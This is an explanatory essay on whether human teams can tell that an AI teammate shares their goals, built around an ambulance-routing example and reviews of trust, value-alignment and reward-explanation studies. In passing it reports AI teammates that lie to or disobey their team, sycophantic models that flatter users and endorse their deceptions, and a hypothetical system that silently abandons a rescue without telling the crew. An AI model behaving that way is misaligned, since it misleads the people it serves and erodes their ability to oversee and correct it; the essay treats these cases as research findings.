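# Whether people can know that an AI teammate shares their goals

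## What does it mean for an AI system to share a team's goals?

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system that have distinct roles and depend on each other to reach a common result. Researchers have studied people's trust in such technology in fields including medicine, driving, education, cybersecurity and the military. People on these teams have to judge whether the AI system can do its part and whether it pursues the same goals they do. Ability is weak evidence of shared goals, because a system can be very good at reaching a goal that its teammates would reject.

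A storm rescue shows how. Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues (2021), in *There is No "AI" in Teams*, describe a region that has lost power, communications and many of its roads. A ground unit searches for victims with a driver, a navigator, a medic, a drone that carries thermal sensors and a second AI system built into a ground vehicle. Elsewhere, planners argue over where to send resources, with help from an AI system that projects further damage. Suppose, going a step beyond their example, that the planners' system also assigns the vehicles. It has to get an ambulance to a street where people are trapped. The short way runs through an underpass that is taking on water, and the long way runs over a ridge. The crew would accept ten minutes of delay to avoid one percentage point of risk of losing the vehicle and everyone in it. The system's choices reflect a rate of four minutes. With some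 illustrative figures, and with risk converted into minutes at each rate, the options look like this:

| Route | Travel time | Risk of losing the vehicle | Total cost at the crew's rate | Total cost at the system's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underpass | 20 min | 3% | 50 min | 32 min |
| Ridge road | 35 min | 0.5% | 40 min | 37 min |

The system sends the ambulance through the underpass. Its forecasts of traffic and water may be flawless, and a better flood model would not change the assignment. The choice is still ten minutes worse than the alternative by the crew's standard, because the system puts the people in the vehicle at more risk than the crew would accept to shorten the wait for the people in the street.

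In formal work, a *reward function* is a formula that scores outcomes, and the *reward weights* are the numbers in it that set how much each feature counts, which here is ten or four minutes per point of risk. An AI system's *objective* is what its choices tend to bring about or maximise, regardless of how it is described in the system's messages or by its makers. Theorists use a reward function to represent the objective, which is convenient, but the formula the designers wrote may differ from the finished system's objective.

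*Actual alignment* is the degree to which the objective leads to choices that are good by the team's own standard. It does not require identical weights, because on the wet night above, every system that counts a point of risk as more than six minutes will choose the ridge road, as the crew would. But agreement in a single case does not prove much. On a dry day, with the risk at half a percent on both roads, the crew and the four-minute system both pick the underpass, so their choices do not show that their weights differ. Only a *divergent situation*, one in which an aligned and a misaligned system would choose differently, can reveal the difference.

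*Perceived alignment* is the degree to which team members believe that the system's objective matches theirs. *Trust* is broader. *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), a chapter of a US National Academies committee report on human-AI teaming, defines it, following Lee and See (2004), as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A crew may withhold trust because it doubts the system's flood maps or the system's priorities. Many studies cannot separate these doubts because they measure trust as reliance, meaning whether people do what the system recommends. Reliance can also change for reasons other than trust. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which compliance doubled once participants saw why a path planner recommended re-routing a drone, and their trust in the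 planner no longer predicted whether they complied.

### Four combinations of fact and belief

Actual and perceived alignment can vary independently. If a system weighs risk as the crew does, and the crew believes so, the driver takes the longer ridge road it assigns without argument or delay. If the crew distrusts the same system, the outcome is worse because the driver dismisses the long route as too cautious and takes the underpass instead.

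After a dry month in which every assignment from the four-minute system looked sensible, the crew may trust it fully when the water rises and drive in. This combination is the most dangerous, partly because nothing in the crew's experience warned them. If the crew instead doubts the system and has a human planner check every wet-weather route, the checks take time and staff, but the crew keeps its vehicle.

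A belief about whether an AI system shares a team's goals can be true without being well founded. If crew members distrust a misaligned system because they dislike its synthetic voice, their belief is true but their reason is bad, and they would also distrust an aligned system with a similar voice. To have good grounds, they need evidence that would probably have been different if the system's objective had been different.

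### Can a team take its common goal for granted?

The question of shared goals hardly comes up with simple automation. Lyons and colleagues compare a pilot's relation to an autopilot with the same pilot's likely reaction to an autonomous drone that replaces a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on both machines. The pilot sets the autopilot's heading and can easily verify what it does, but flying with the drone means giving up control and trusting it to provide cover when the mission goes wrong. Lyons and colleagues argue that when people cannot see what determines a partner's actions, they may need to attribute capabilities and goals to it before they can cooperate with it.

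The National Academies committee found that research on teams, AI and trust in automation has mostly assumed that team members share goals, and concluded that "any assumption of shared goals in teaming merits examination." This is expert judgement rather than an experimental result, and the two AI team members the committee names as examples are fictional (HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the narrator of the Murderbot stories). The committee's reasoning also draws on military operations across land, sea and air, where new information can bring one unit's goals into conflict with another's, and civilian safety can conflict with mission success. An AI system may also meet conditions unlike those in its training, which the committee expects to harm both goal alignment and trust.

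The National Academies' companion chapter, *Human-AI Teaming Processes and Effectiveness* (2022), states that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear." It tentatively proposes that effective teammates understand the team's overarching goal and have individual goals that may differ but do not conflict. This definition does not require identical priorities, which would be too much to ask even of human teammates. For example, a medic who wants to reach the worst injured first and a driver who wants to keep the ambulance running can share a goal in this sense.

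The committee adds that people may distrust an AI system that performs well because it acts on a wider range of information than they have, a problem that particularly affects well-designed systems. For example, the rescue system might use the crew's own rate of ten minutes but also receive readings from an upstream river gauge that the crew cannot read. The crew sees a dry underpass, puts the risk at half a percent and would take the short way. The system forecasts a three percent risk, so it assigns the ridge road. To the driver, this looks like indifference to the people waiting. The committee calls this misaligned goals, but it seems more exact to say that the immediate aims have diverged while the objective is the same, because the two problems have different remedies. Showing the crew the gauge reading would resolve this disagreement but would not fix a system with the wrong weights.

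Drawing on work by Chiou and Lee (2021), the National Academies committee distinguishes two activities within teamwork. *Coordination* is the timing or arrangement of joint decisions. *Cooperation* is the negotiation and alignment of individual goals where they differ from the joint goal, and the best sign of it is that a member gives up some individual benefit for the sake of the team. A team can coordinate poorly even when its members' goals are aligned. The committee describes a study of a three-member crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft, in which a synthetic teammate could communicate with the people in restricted English but did not anticipate what they needed to know. The people had to ask for information, targets took longer to process, the people began to behave like the synthetic teammate, and coordination broke down across the team. A team can also coordinate well when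 its members' goals are not aligned. The four-minute system, for example, may dispatch every vehicle exactly on time.

Among people, the usual evidence of cooperation is what psychologists call a strain test, a situation in which one person can help another only by giving something up. People who help anyway strengthen trust in the relationship. This test is hard to apply to machines. A colleague who gives up an hour of sleep has lost something, but whether an AI system loses anything when it releases a vehicle to another unit depends on its objective. If its reward function scores the release highly, the system has given up nothing. Observers would therefore need to know a good deal about the objective, which is what they are trying to find out, before they could interpret the release as a sacrifice.

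### Stricter accounts of shared intention

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued that acting together, rather than just side by side, takes more than compatible goals. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) compare ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic act at the same time and are coordinated by traffic rules, but they aren't working as a team. Drivers in a convoy are, and Cohen and Levesque attribute the difference to mental properties that the convoy's members share.

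*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes a convoy in which driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this, but that is not enough to keep them together. If A makes an odd turn, B may conclude that A is lost and make other plans. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. They can separate even though both mean well, because either could privately come to think that the goal has been met or is hopeless, and each knows this of the other.

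Their repair is the *joint persistent goal*. Two agents have one, with respect to some result *p*, when three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet the case.
2. They mutually believe that both want *p* to come about.
3. Until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, or is impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it has lapsed, they mutually believe that each holds *p* at least as a "weak goal".

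An agent holds *p* as a weak goal if it is still pursuing *p*, or if it has discovered that *p* is achieved or impossible and is now trying to make that known to the other agent. A member who learns privately that the goal is out of reach may therefore stop pursuing it, but remains committed to telling the team. Suppose the rescue system hears that the trapped people have already got out, and sends the ambulance elsewhere without telling the crew. This may be the best use of the ambulance, but it is defective as joint action because the crew goes on planning for a rescue that the system has dropped.

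In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (2022) reaches a related result by asking what it would take for two people to share an intention to travel to Boston. Each intends that they travel together and that this come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out forcing the other into the trunk of a car. Each also intends that their more detailed plans fit together and that each respond to what the other does. Other things equal, each person's intention persists only if the other's does. All of this is largely out in the open, in the sense that each has access to evidence of what the other intends.

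Two parties can share an intention of this kind for different reasons. One traveller may go for the museums and the other to see a sister. They can also leave parts of the plan open, which causes the problem in the rescue case. The crew and the planners' system might both intend to evacuate the street together, but one might plan to use the ridge and the other the underpass. Their plans would then fail Bratman's condition that plans mesh, even though both would state the same goal.

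If sharing an intention includes having evidence of the other's intention, as his last condition requires, then a system whose objective happens to match the crew's without anyone knowing does not meet the conditions. On a looser view, the system shares the crew's goal even though the crew doesn't know it.

These theories do not by themselves exclude machines. Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient and allows that other psychological mechanisms might also make joint action possible, so a machine that fails his conditions could still act jointly in some other way. Levesque and colleagues use belief and goal as operators in a formal logic, and they say in a footnote that readers may take "his" as "its" when the agent is a robot. Neither paper tries to settle whether present AI systems have intentions or beliefs in the sense that either theory needs.

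### Tool or teammate

Some researchers think it is a mistake to describe people and computers as a team. Shneiderman gives several reasons in *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*. Computers are not legally or morally responsible participants, so a person must answer for what they do. They also have strengths that people lack, such as huge databases and superhuman sensors, and designers who think of them as teammates may be tempted to imitate people instead of using those strengths. The designers of one rescue robot, for example, had it describe its video images to the operators in text messages, when showing the images would have given them more information faster. He also thinks creativity belongs to the human operators. He prefers the model of the Mars rovers and of surgical robots that a surgeon guides from a console, which combine a high degree of automation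 with human control.

Shneiderman quotes with approval Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass's line that "robots fail as teammates". Groom and Nass reasoned that the label leads people to expect a human role, and that people react badly when the machine cannot fill it. Carter-Browne and colleagues argue the reverse, although their title suggests that they agree. They call Groom and Nass's argument circular because defining teammates as human excludes AI systems by definition. This charge fits the bare claim that teaming is inherently human, but it does not answer the reasons behind the claim. Carter-Browne and colleagues answer those separately, which they would hardly need to do if the argument were only a definition.

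They respond to the worry about false expectations by saying that AI systems should present themselves as machines and be frank about their limits, which seems right. They respond to the objection that a machine cannot take part in trust by saying that it could estimate how reliable its teammates are, and that it is vulnerable whenever it depends on their input. The first point is plausible, but the second uses "vulnerable" too loosely, since any program that waits for input would be vulnerable in that sense. They respond to the objection that AI systems are inflexible by saying that a teammate needs flexibility only within its task. That is a fair reply for a drone with one job, but a weaker one for a system that must re-plan a rescue as roads flood.

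They replace humanness with a functional test. A teammate must be able to affect the others' problems, work toward a common higher-level goal and coordinate its actions with theirs. A smart speaker that only obeys commands does not pass, and neither does any AI system without an independent view of the team's goals that it can share with the others. In their rescue example, a ground vehicle ordered to search location A should be able to report that the search belongs in location B. They also want the system never to go against direct orders or the collective goals, but they do not say what it should do if the two still conflict after it has reported the problem. The National Academies committee takes a similar functional view, that an AI system can be a team member if it takes on a role and works interdependently with the others. The committee points out that human-animal pairs make good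 teams, and that calling a system a teammate does not imply that it resembles a person or that people give up control of it.

The dispute over whether AI should be more like a tool or a teammate remains open, and a 2025 set of essays, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?*, takes it up again. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* argues that the choice between two metaphors hides things practitioners need to know, and explores "sidekick" as a third. Part of the disagreement is about the effects of the word "teammate". In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson warns that the label can backfire, and her recent work suggests that it may make people less willing to work with AI agents.

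None of this settles whether a given system shares a given team's goals. Carter-Browne and colleagues define a team as having shared goals, so calling a system a teammate in their sense assumes that it does. If we call it a tool instead, the question remains. On Shneiderman's view, a designer or an operator is responsible for the rate of four minutes per point of risk, but someone still has to find out what the rate is.

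That discovery concerns the functional sense of shared goals, as does the evidence from behavioural tests, trust experiments and audits of trained models. Such studies can test whether a system makes the choices its team would endorse, and whether people's beliefs about the system match the result. They are not designed to establish whether a machine intends a joint activity the way Bratman's travellers do.

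## What makes people believe that an AI system shares their goals?

Team members cannot inspect an AI system's reward weights, so they have to judge whether it shares their goals from what it recommends, how its recommendations turn out and what messages it sends. Researchers have varied each of these in experiments, but most measured trust instead of perceived alignment. Trust also depends on how capable people think the system is.

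### How a robot can infer a person's priorities

The most direct experiments varied how closely a robot's goals actually matched a person's and measured the effect on trust. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) used a video game in which a soldier searches 40 sites in a town for threats. At each site, a drone reports the probability of a threat. A second system, which the researchers call the robot, then recommends either sending for an armoured vehicle or going straight in. The vehicle protects the soldier but takes extra time, and the participant makes the final choice. Like the ambulance crew at the flooding underpass, participants have to trade risk against time, and they differ in how much risk they will accept to save time.

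In much earlier work, including the Scout Exploration Game, a person who knew the correct reward function supervised the robots. Here the participant and the robot each have their own weights, and neither set is the correct one. The robot estimates the participant's weights by *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for good actions, while the inverse problem starts from someone's actions and searches for the reward function that would explain them. The Bayesian version keeps a probability for every candidate answer and revises it after each choice:

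1. Give the participant an unknown weight *w* on health, between 0 and 1, and a weight of 1 − *w* on time. For any value of *w*, each option then has an expected reward, which is minus the weighted sum of its expected costs.
2. Predict the participant's choice for each value of *w*. With a probability equal to their current trust, *t*, participants simply follow the recommendation. Otherwise they decide for themselves, and the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its expected reward, so better options are likelier but mistakes happen. If *q* is the chance that they would pick the recommended option when deciding for themselves, they follow the recommendation with probability *t* + (1 − *t*)*q* and reject it with probability (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*).
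3. Observe the actual choice. Multiply the probability of each candidate *w* by the probability that it had assigned to that choice, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
4. Take the average of the resulting distribution as the estimate of *w*, and repeat at the next site.

Suppose the drone reports a 70% chance of a threat, and that injury and delay each take away 10 points before weighting. For simplicity, assume that *w* is either 0.5 or 0.8 and that the two values start out equally likely. The robot recommends going straight in, but the participant sends for the vehicle. Someone with a weight of 0.5 would make that choice unaided about 18% of the time, and someone with a weight of 0.8 about 97% of the time. After this one refusal, the probability that the participant has the higher weight rises from 50% to 84%.

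If the robot had recommended the vehicle and the participant had agreed, the same action would have been much weaker evidence. With trust at 0.6, the probability of the higher weight would rise only to about 60%, since a trusting participant might have followed the advice whatever their priorities. A robot therefore learns most slowly about the values of people who trust it highly, because complying with its advice reveals less than objecting to it.

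### When adapting to a person raised trust

The researchers compared three versions of the robot. The first used fixed weights and assumed that the participant shared them. The second learned the participant's weights and used them to predict what the participant would do, but still based its recommendations on its own fixed weights. The third learned the participant's weights and adopted them as its own. Every participant completed one mission with each version, in rotated order, and rated their trust on a slider after every site.

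The first report covered 12 engineering students, who trusted the adaptive robot most. Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, then reported two experiments that differed in where the robot started. In one, with 30 students, the starting estimate came from people who had played an earlier version of the game, and it leaned towards saving health. In the other, with 24 students, the robot started with no information and treated every weight as equally likely. These are the average results:

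| Starting estimate | Measure | Fixed weights | Learns but does not adapt | Learns and adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (30 people) | Trust during the mission (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| | Recommendations followed, of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| | Intention to rely on the robot (1–7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| | Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| None (24 people) | Trust during the mission (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
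| | Recommendations followed, of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| | Intention to rely on the robot (1–7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| | Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Without a starting estimate, participants trusted the adapting robot more than the fixed one, by 0.23, or a little more than one standard deviation of the ratings. They also felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better. However, when the researchers scored team performance by each participant's stated priorities, they found no statistically significant differences in either experiment.

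The middle version learned the participants' priorities about as well as the adaptive one did, but when it had no starting estimate, its trust score was almost the same as that of the robot that learned nothing. Learning what people wanted did not increase their trust unless the robot's recommendations also served those priorities.

When the robots started with a good estimate, adapting made no difference to trust, probably because there was little left to adapt to. The participants resembled the people whose earlier choices had supplied the estimate, so all three robots were close to them from the first site. The only significant difference was that participants intended to rely less on the adaptive robot than on the fixed one. Bhat, Shi and colleagues suggest that the small adjustments made the adaptive robot harder to predict. That is possible, but they proposed this after seeing an unexpected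 result on one of several measures, so it needs a separate test.

All the participants were students at one university, and there were fewer of them than the number of publications suggests. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports the same 24 people again. The first 12 were probably among them too, since data collection was still under way when the report on them appeared. The team never asked participants whether they thought the robot shared their priorities. The trust scores are consistent with a change in perceived alignment, but participants could also have judged the unadapted robots incompetent.

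### The role of risk

The 2024 chapter adds a simulation that varied how dangerous the town was. A robot with the wrong weights kept most of the simulated person's trust when 30% of sites held a threat, but lost it when 70% did.

The game's penalties explain why. Suppose a person puts 70% of the weight on health and a robot puts 50% on it. At a site with a 30% chance of a threat, both do better on average by going in without the armoured vehicle. At a 70% chance, the person wants the vehicle, but the robot still recommends going without it. A dangerous town has more sites where the two disagree, so the difference in weights shows up in the robot's advice, whereas in a safe town it mostly stays hidden. Bhat and colleagues conclude that alignment matters for trust only when the risk is high. It would be more careful to say that misalignment reduces trust only when something reveals it, since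 the robot's weights differ from the person's just as much in the safe town.

Conversely, trust was generally low when the simulated person and the robot were both extremely cautious, even though their weights matched. The robot chose what was best on average, but the simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome, so the armoured vehicle looked like a waste of time when a site turned out to be empty.

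These results partly follow from the assumptions, because the researchers programmed the simulated people to gain or lose trust based on how well each recommendation turned out, judged by their own weights. The experiment with real people used only one danger level, with threats at 23 of the 40 sites, so it does not test the claim about risk. It supports the finding that adapting helps in a dangerous task, but does not show whether real people would forgive a misaligned robot in a safe one.

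### Similar values and stated goals

In *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021), 89 people each worked with five agents in scenarios about rescuing a hostage. The agents were designed to have values that resembled the participant's own to different degrees. Participants gave higher trust ratings to the agents whose values they rated as more similar to theirs.

This addresses the question more directly than the Michigan team's trust sliders, but the direction of influence is harder to establish. Both ratings came from the same person about the same agent, and someone who likes an agent's advice may conclude both that it is trustworthy and that it shares their values. That could produce the correlation even if people never judged the agent's goals separately.

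Teams can also try to establish that they share goals by stating them aloud. *Let's Think Together!* (Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues, 2022) studied three-member teams in NeoCITIES, a simulation in which players allocate scarce emergency resources under time pressure. Some teams had one AI member, some had two, and a control group was all human. Explicitly shared goals and communication about actions especially helped the teams with AI members. However, people in those teams trusted their AI teammates less and felt less that the team thought alike.

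The finding about shared goals deserves less weight than the comparison between team types, because Schelble and colleagues decided how many AI systems each team had, but not which teams stated their goals. Teams that stated their goals may have differed in other ways, such as being better organised from the start.

Chatbots raise a related problem, because people often leave their real goal out of the request. Attig, Winzer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding successful human–AI teaming*, had 182 people use four versions of a chatbot to find and correct errors in short encyclopedia articles. Three versions differed in how well they served the user's goal and how freely they went beyond the literal request. The fourth, included for comparison, did not do what users asked. Participants rated each version on cooperation, warmth, competence, usefulness, trustworthiness and how easily they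 could follow what it did.

Participants preferred the chatbot that worked out the goal behind the request and went beyond the wording to serve it. A chatbot that kept rigidly to the wording did worse, as did those that failed to meet the goal. Participants valued autonomy only when it served what they wanted.

In this task, however, serving the goal and being useful are nearly the same thing. A chatbot that catches errors the user forgot to mention looks both cooperative and competent, and we cannot tell from the ratings which impression came first. An experiment to separate the two would need a chatbot that is equally good at finding errors but uses them for a different goal, for instance by correcting only the errors that embarrass a rival publisher.

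### Showing people that the system knows their goal

An AI system can also display its guess about what a person wants. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested this in a game where a human "worker" walks to one of four numbered stations and an AI "fetcher" has to bring the right tool there without being told which station it is. Whenever the worker moves away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales the rest. Once one station passes 95%, the fetcher treats it as the goal. Until then, it heads for ground that the most likely stations have in common, or waits.

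The researchers recruited 313 people online and analysed data from 279. One group saw every station that the fetcher still considered possible, a second could press a button to see this information, and a third never saw it. Each person played four scenarios three times. The display made no significant difference to the number of steps (*p* = 0.965), the time taken (*p* = 0.928), mental workload (*p* = 0.235) or satisfaction (*p* = 0.11).

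Amitai and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the display improved people's perception of the collaboration, and they say so in their subtitle. Their evidence is written comments. Of the people who never saw the display, 36% expressed confusion about the fetcher, while 49% of those who always saw it described deliberately trying to influence the fetcher. ChatGPT sorted these comments into themes, using a prompt that told it to look for differences between the groups, and the first author checked the result. An analyst who knows which group wrote each comment and is told to find differences will probably find some. The satisfaction questionnaire measured people's perception more directly and showed no clear gain. The comments do suggest, more narrowly, that the display helped people understand the fetcher's movements.

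Amitai and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people's trust rose when agents communicated their intentions, but performance stayed the same. The pattern in their title may therefore be real, even though their own ratings support it only weakly.

*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found that a robot that inferred people's goals from their movements improved both the team's measured performance and people's opinion of it. This appears to conflict with the results above because the experiment varied something different, namely whether the robot used its inferences to choose its own tasks. In the fetching game, the fetcher acted on its inferences in every group, and only the display changed. People gain from a partner that acts on a correct guess about their goal, but it is less clear that they gain anything more from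 seeing the guess.

They would also learn little about alignment from seeing the display. It showed the fetcher's estimate of the worker's goal, and any system trying to obstruct the worker would need the same estimate. One robot in the Michigan experiments, for example, accurately learned people's priorities but acted on different ones.

### Disobedience, lies and harmful acts

People revise their beliefs when a teammate does something they object to. *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* describes three-person teams in which a researcher's confederate secretly played the AI member. The supposed AI acted either ethically or unethically in each of three missions, and its unethical acts affected nearly every measure of trust.

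*I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain* (Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, 2024) found in an online experiment with 156 people that explanations helped trust when an AI teammate had disobeyed a human order, but hurt it when the AI had lied. One plausible reason is that a teammate that disobeys may have rejected the team's goal or may have seen a better way to reach it, and an explanation can support the second reading. Explaining a lie confirms that the AI meant to deceive, and the listener has reason to doubt the explanation because they have just caught the AI lying.

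In the rescue example, mentioning the upstream gauge would support the more charitable reading of an order to take the ridge road. But a four-minute system could send an equally reassuring message before an assignment that the crew would reject. The experiment measured trust, so it cannot show whether people would have been right to accept either explanation.

### Agreement and flattery

In the Michigan experiments, trust rose along with agreement. With no starting estimate, participants followed about 28 of the fixed robot's 40 recommendations and nearly 36 of the adaptive robot's. Bhat and colleagues suggest that this agreement itself lowered workload and raised trust, since participants usually had enough information to decide without the robot and acted much the same whichever version advised them. If so, a robot with no goals for the soldier's health or the mission time might have earned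 similar trust just by predicting each participant's choice and recommending it.

A language model can easily supply such agreement. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, people who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

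That result comes close to showing trust without shared goals, at least for anyone whose considered aim was to mend the relationship. The participants took agreement as a good sign, but a model that served that aim would sometimes have told them they were wrong. The experiments measured trust and preference, so perceived alignment again has to be inferred. The inference is a small one, because people who feel that an adviser is on their side have something very like the belief that it shares their goals.

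Agreeing with users does not always make them trust an AI system more. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) varied whether a chatbot adapted its answers to the user's opinions and whether its manner was friendly, with 224 participants. Agreement raised trust in the less friendly chatbot, apparently because it made the chatbot seem more genuine, but it made the friendly chatbot seem less genuine and lowered trust in it. People can evidently become suspicious of a system that is warm and also agrees with everything, but only if they notice the combination, and they may not notice the same behaviour in a system with a cool, professional manner.

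The stakes also affect how people judge a system. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, reports on a study by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao of chatbots that give morally significant advice. People's trust depended on the chatbot's ethical choice and on whether its style suited the severity of the situation, so neither a friendly nor a logical style consistently earned more trust. When little was at stake, a warm tone could make the chatbot seem caring and morally concerned. Teams usually get to know a system when little is at stake, on practice runs and dry days, which is also when its choices are least likely to reveal how it weighs its goals.

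People's own priorities can also change over a longer relationship with an AI system. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) argues that more personalised and capable AI agents may create a perception of deeper relationships, in which the user and the system influence each other and the user's preferences and perceptions change as a result. The argument is conceptual, not experimental, but it points to a gap in the studies above, which mostly treat the person's goals as fixed. An ambulance crew that has worked with the four-minute system for a year may come to regard four minutes for a point of risk as a normal trade-off. Its members would then be right to believe that the system shares their priorities, but judging whether this was a success would require knowing what they had thought before the system arrived.

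## Can an AI system explain its objectives so that teammates understand them?

Most participants in the experiments above had to guess an AI system's goals from its advice, manner and results. Designers can also build a system that communicates its objective directly. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) sorts the methods for doing this into two families. One describes the features in the reward function and their weights. The other shows behaviour and leaves people to work out the weights.

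The planners' system in the storm rescue could explain its objectives in several ways. Its reward function is short enough to state in full, since it subtracts one point for each minute of travel and four for each percentage point of risk. The system could also explain a single decision by showing the crew that the underpass loses 20 points for travel and 12 for risk, while the ridge road loses 35 and 2. If it weighed forty features instead of two, it could list the few with the largest weights, or combine water depth, current and debris into one feature called road danger. It could also replay the routes it chose in earlier storms.

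A useful description has to include the trade-off between speed and safety, for example that the four-minute system will accept another point of risk whenever doing so saves more than four minutes. If the crew were told only that the system values both speed and safety, that would be true, but they would learn nothing from it because they value both too.

Stating the weights outright is the most complete method, but Sanneman and Shah point out several ways it can fail. People may be unable to keep many features in mind at once. The features inside a system trained by deep reinforcement learning may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Even people who understand every weight may be unable to predict what the system will do. For example, a driver who knows the four-minute figure still has to combine it with a flood forecast to predict whether the ambulance will go through the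 water.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether two ways of explaining single decisions helped 124 people understand an AI agent that played a simple strategy game. Bars showed how much each kind of reward contributed to a decision, and *saliency maps* highlighted the parts of the game that had influenced it. The bars significantly improved people's understanding of the agent only when shown together with the maps. Perhaps the bars meant little to people who couldn't see what they referred to.

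### Motion that reveals a goal

A machine can most simply communicate which of a few goals it is pursuing. Suppose a robot arm is reaching towards two bottles that stand close together. If it takes the most efficient path, an observer may not be able to tell until late which bottle it will pick up. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes a robot that exaggerates its motion to the right when its goal is the right-hand bottle. That detour would be wasteful if the robot were going for the left bottle, so an observer who expects efficient movement soon rules that bottle out.

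*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) calls a motion *legible* if it lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. A *predictable* motion matches what the observer expects. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict. Someone who already knows that the robot is going for the right-hand bottle expects a direct reach, and finds it odd when the robot exaggerates its motion to make the goal clear.

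Exaggerating a robot's motion helps people read its intent only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limited how far the robot could depart from the expected path, and found that motion beyond that limit confused people and made them less confident that they knew the goal. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues), a later study of people and robots working together, found that legible motion made the work more fluent than predictable motion did. Motion planned only to reach the goal and avoid collisions could harm coordination, making the task less efficient and giving people a worse impression of the collaboration.

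Legible motion shows people where a robot is going, but much less about why. If the ambulance turns early towards the ridge, the crew learns its route. To learn how the system weighs risk against time, the crew would have to see it make several choices in different conditions.

### Teaching by example

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, worked out which choices a self-driving car should show its passengers so that they could anticipate how it would behave in traffic they had not yet seen it handle. This reversed the roles of the Michigan experiments. The car has a model of a person who is trying to infer the car's weights, and it uses the model to choose its examples.

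Like the Michigan robot, the imagined observer revises the probability of each candidate set of weights, θ, after each example:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × P(example 2 | θ) × …

Each factor after the first is the probability that a car with weights θ would have behaved as the observer saw. At every step, the algorithm adds the example that most increases the probability the observer assigns to the true weights. It stops after ten examples, or earlier if no further example would raise it.

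The ambulance example can illustrate this calculation on a small scale. Suppose a new crew member thinks the system's rate is equally likely to be two, four, eight or ten minutes per point of risk, and the true rate is four. On a dry day, the system would take the underpass at any of these rates, so the crew member learns nothing from the choice and the probability of the right answer stays at 25%. On the flooded night, the system would take the underpass only if its rate were below six. It takes the underpass, so the crew member can rule out eight and ten, which raises the probability of the right answer to 50%.

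On a third occasion, a detour adds six minutes and reduces risk by two points, so the choice depends on whether the rate is above three, and the system takes the detour. If the crew member saw this example first, it would rule out only the rate of two and raise the probability of the right answer to 33%. The algorithm therefore shows the flooded night first and then the detour, which leaves four as the only possible rate.

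This calculation treats the observer as a flawless reasoner who discards a candidate as soon as the car's path differs at all from the best path for that candidate. One driving example was enough for such a reasoner, because the best path for every other candidate differed at least slightly from the car's. Real passengers cannot see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues built five models of a more forgiving observer. In some, the observer discards a candidate only if its best path differs from the observed one by more than a threshold, while in others the observer keeps every candidate but considers it less probable as the difference grows. The models measured the difference by the reward lost, by the physical distance between the paths, or by whether both paths followed the same strategy, such as merging in front of another car instead of behind it.

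Huang and colleagues tested these models with 161 people recruited online, not counting those who failed an attention check. Participants watched examples of a simulated car driving on a three-lane road with one other vehicle. The algorithm had chosen these examples from 21,216 possible traffic situations. The car's true weights made it not overly careful about keeping its distance. Participants then saw six new situations, picked which of four paths the car would take, and rated their confidence, which counted in their favour if they were right and against them if they were wrong.

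People did best with examples from the model that used physical distance and a threshold. They did significantly better than people who saw the single example chosen for a flawless reasoner (*p* = 0.025). But Huang and colleagues picked this model as the best of five and then tested it on the same results, which biases the comparison in its favor. Most of the other models did about as well as the one that assumed a flawless reasoner.

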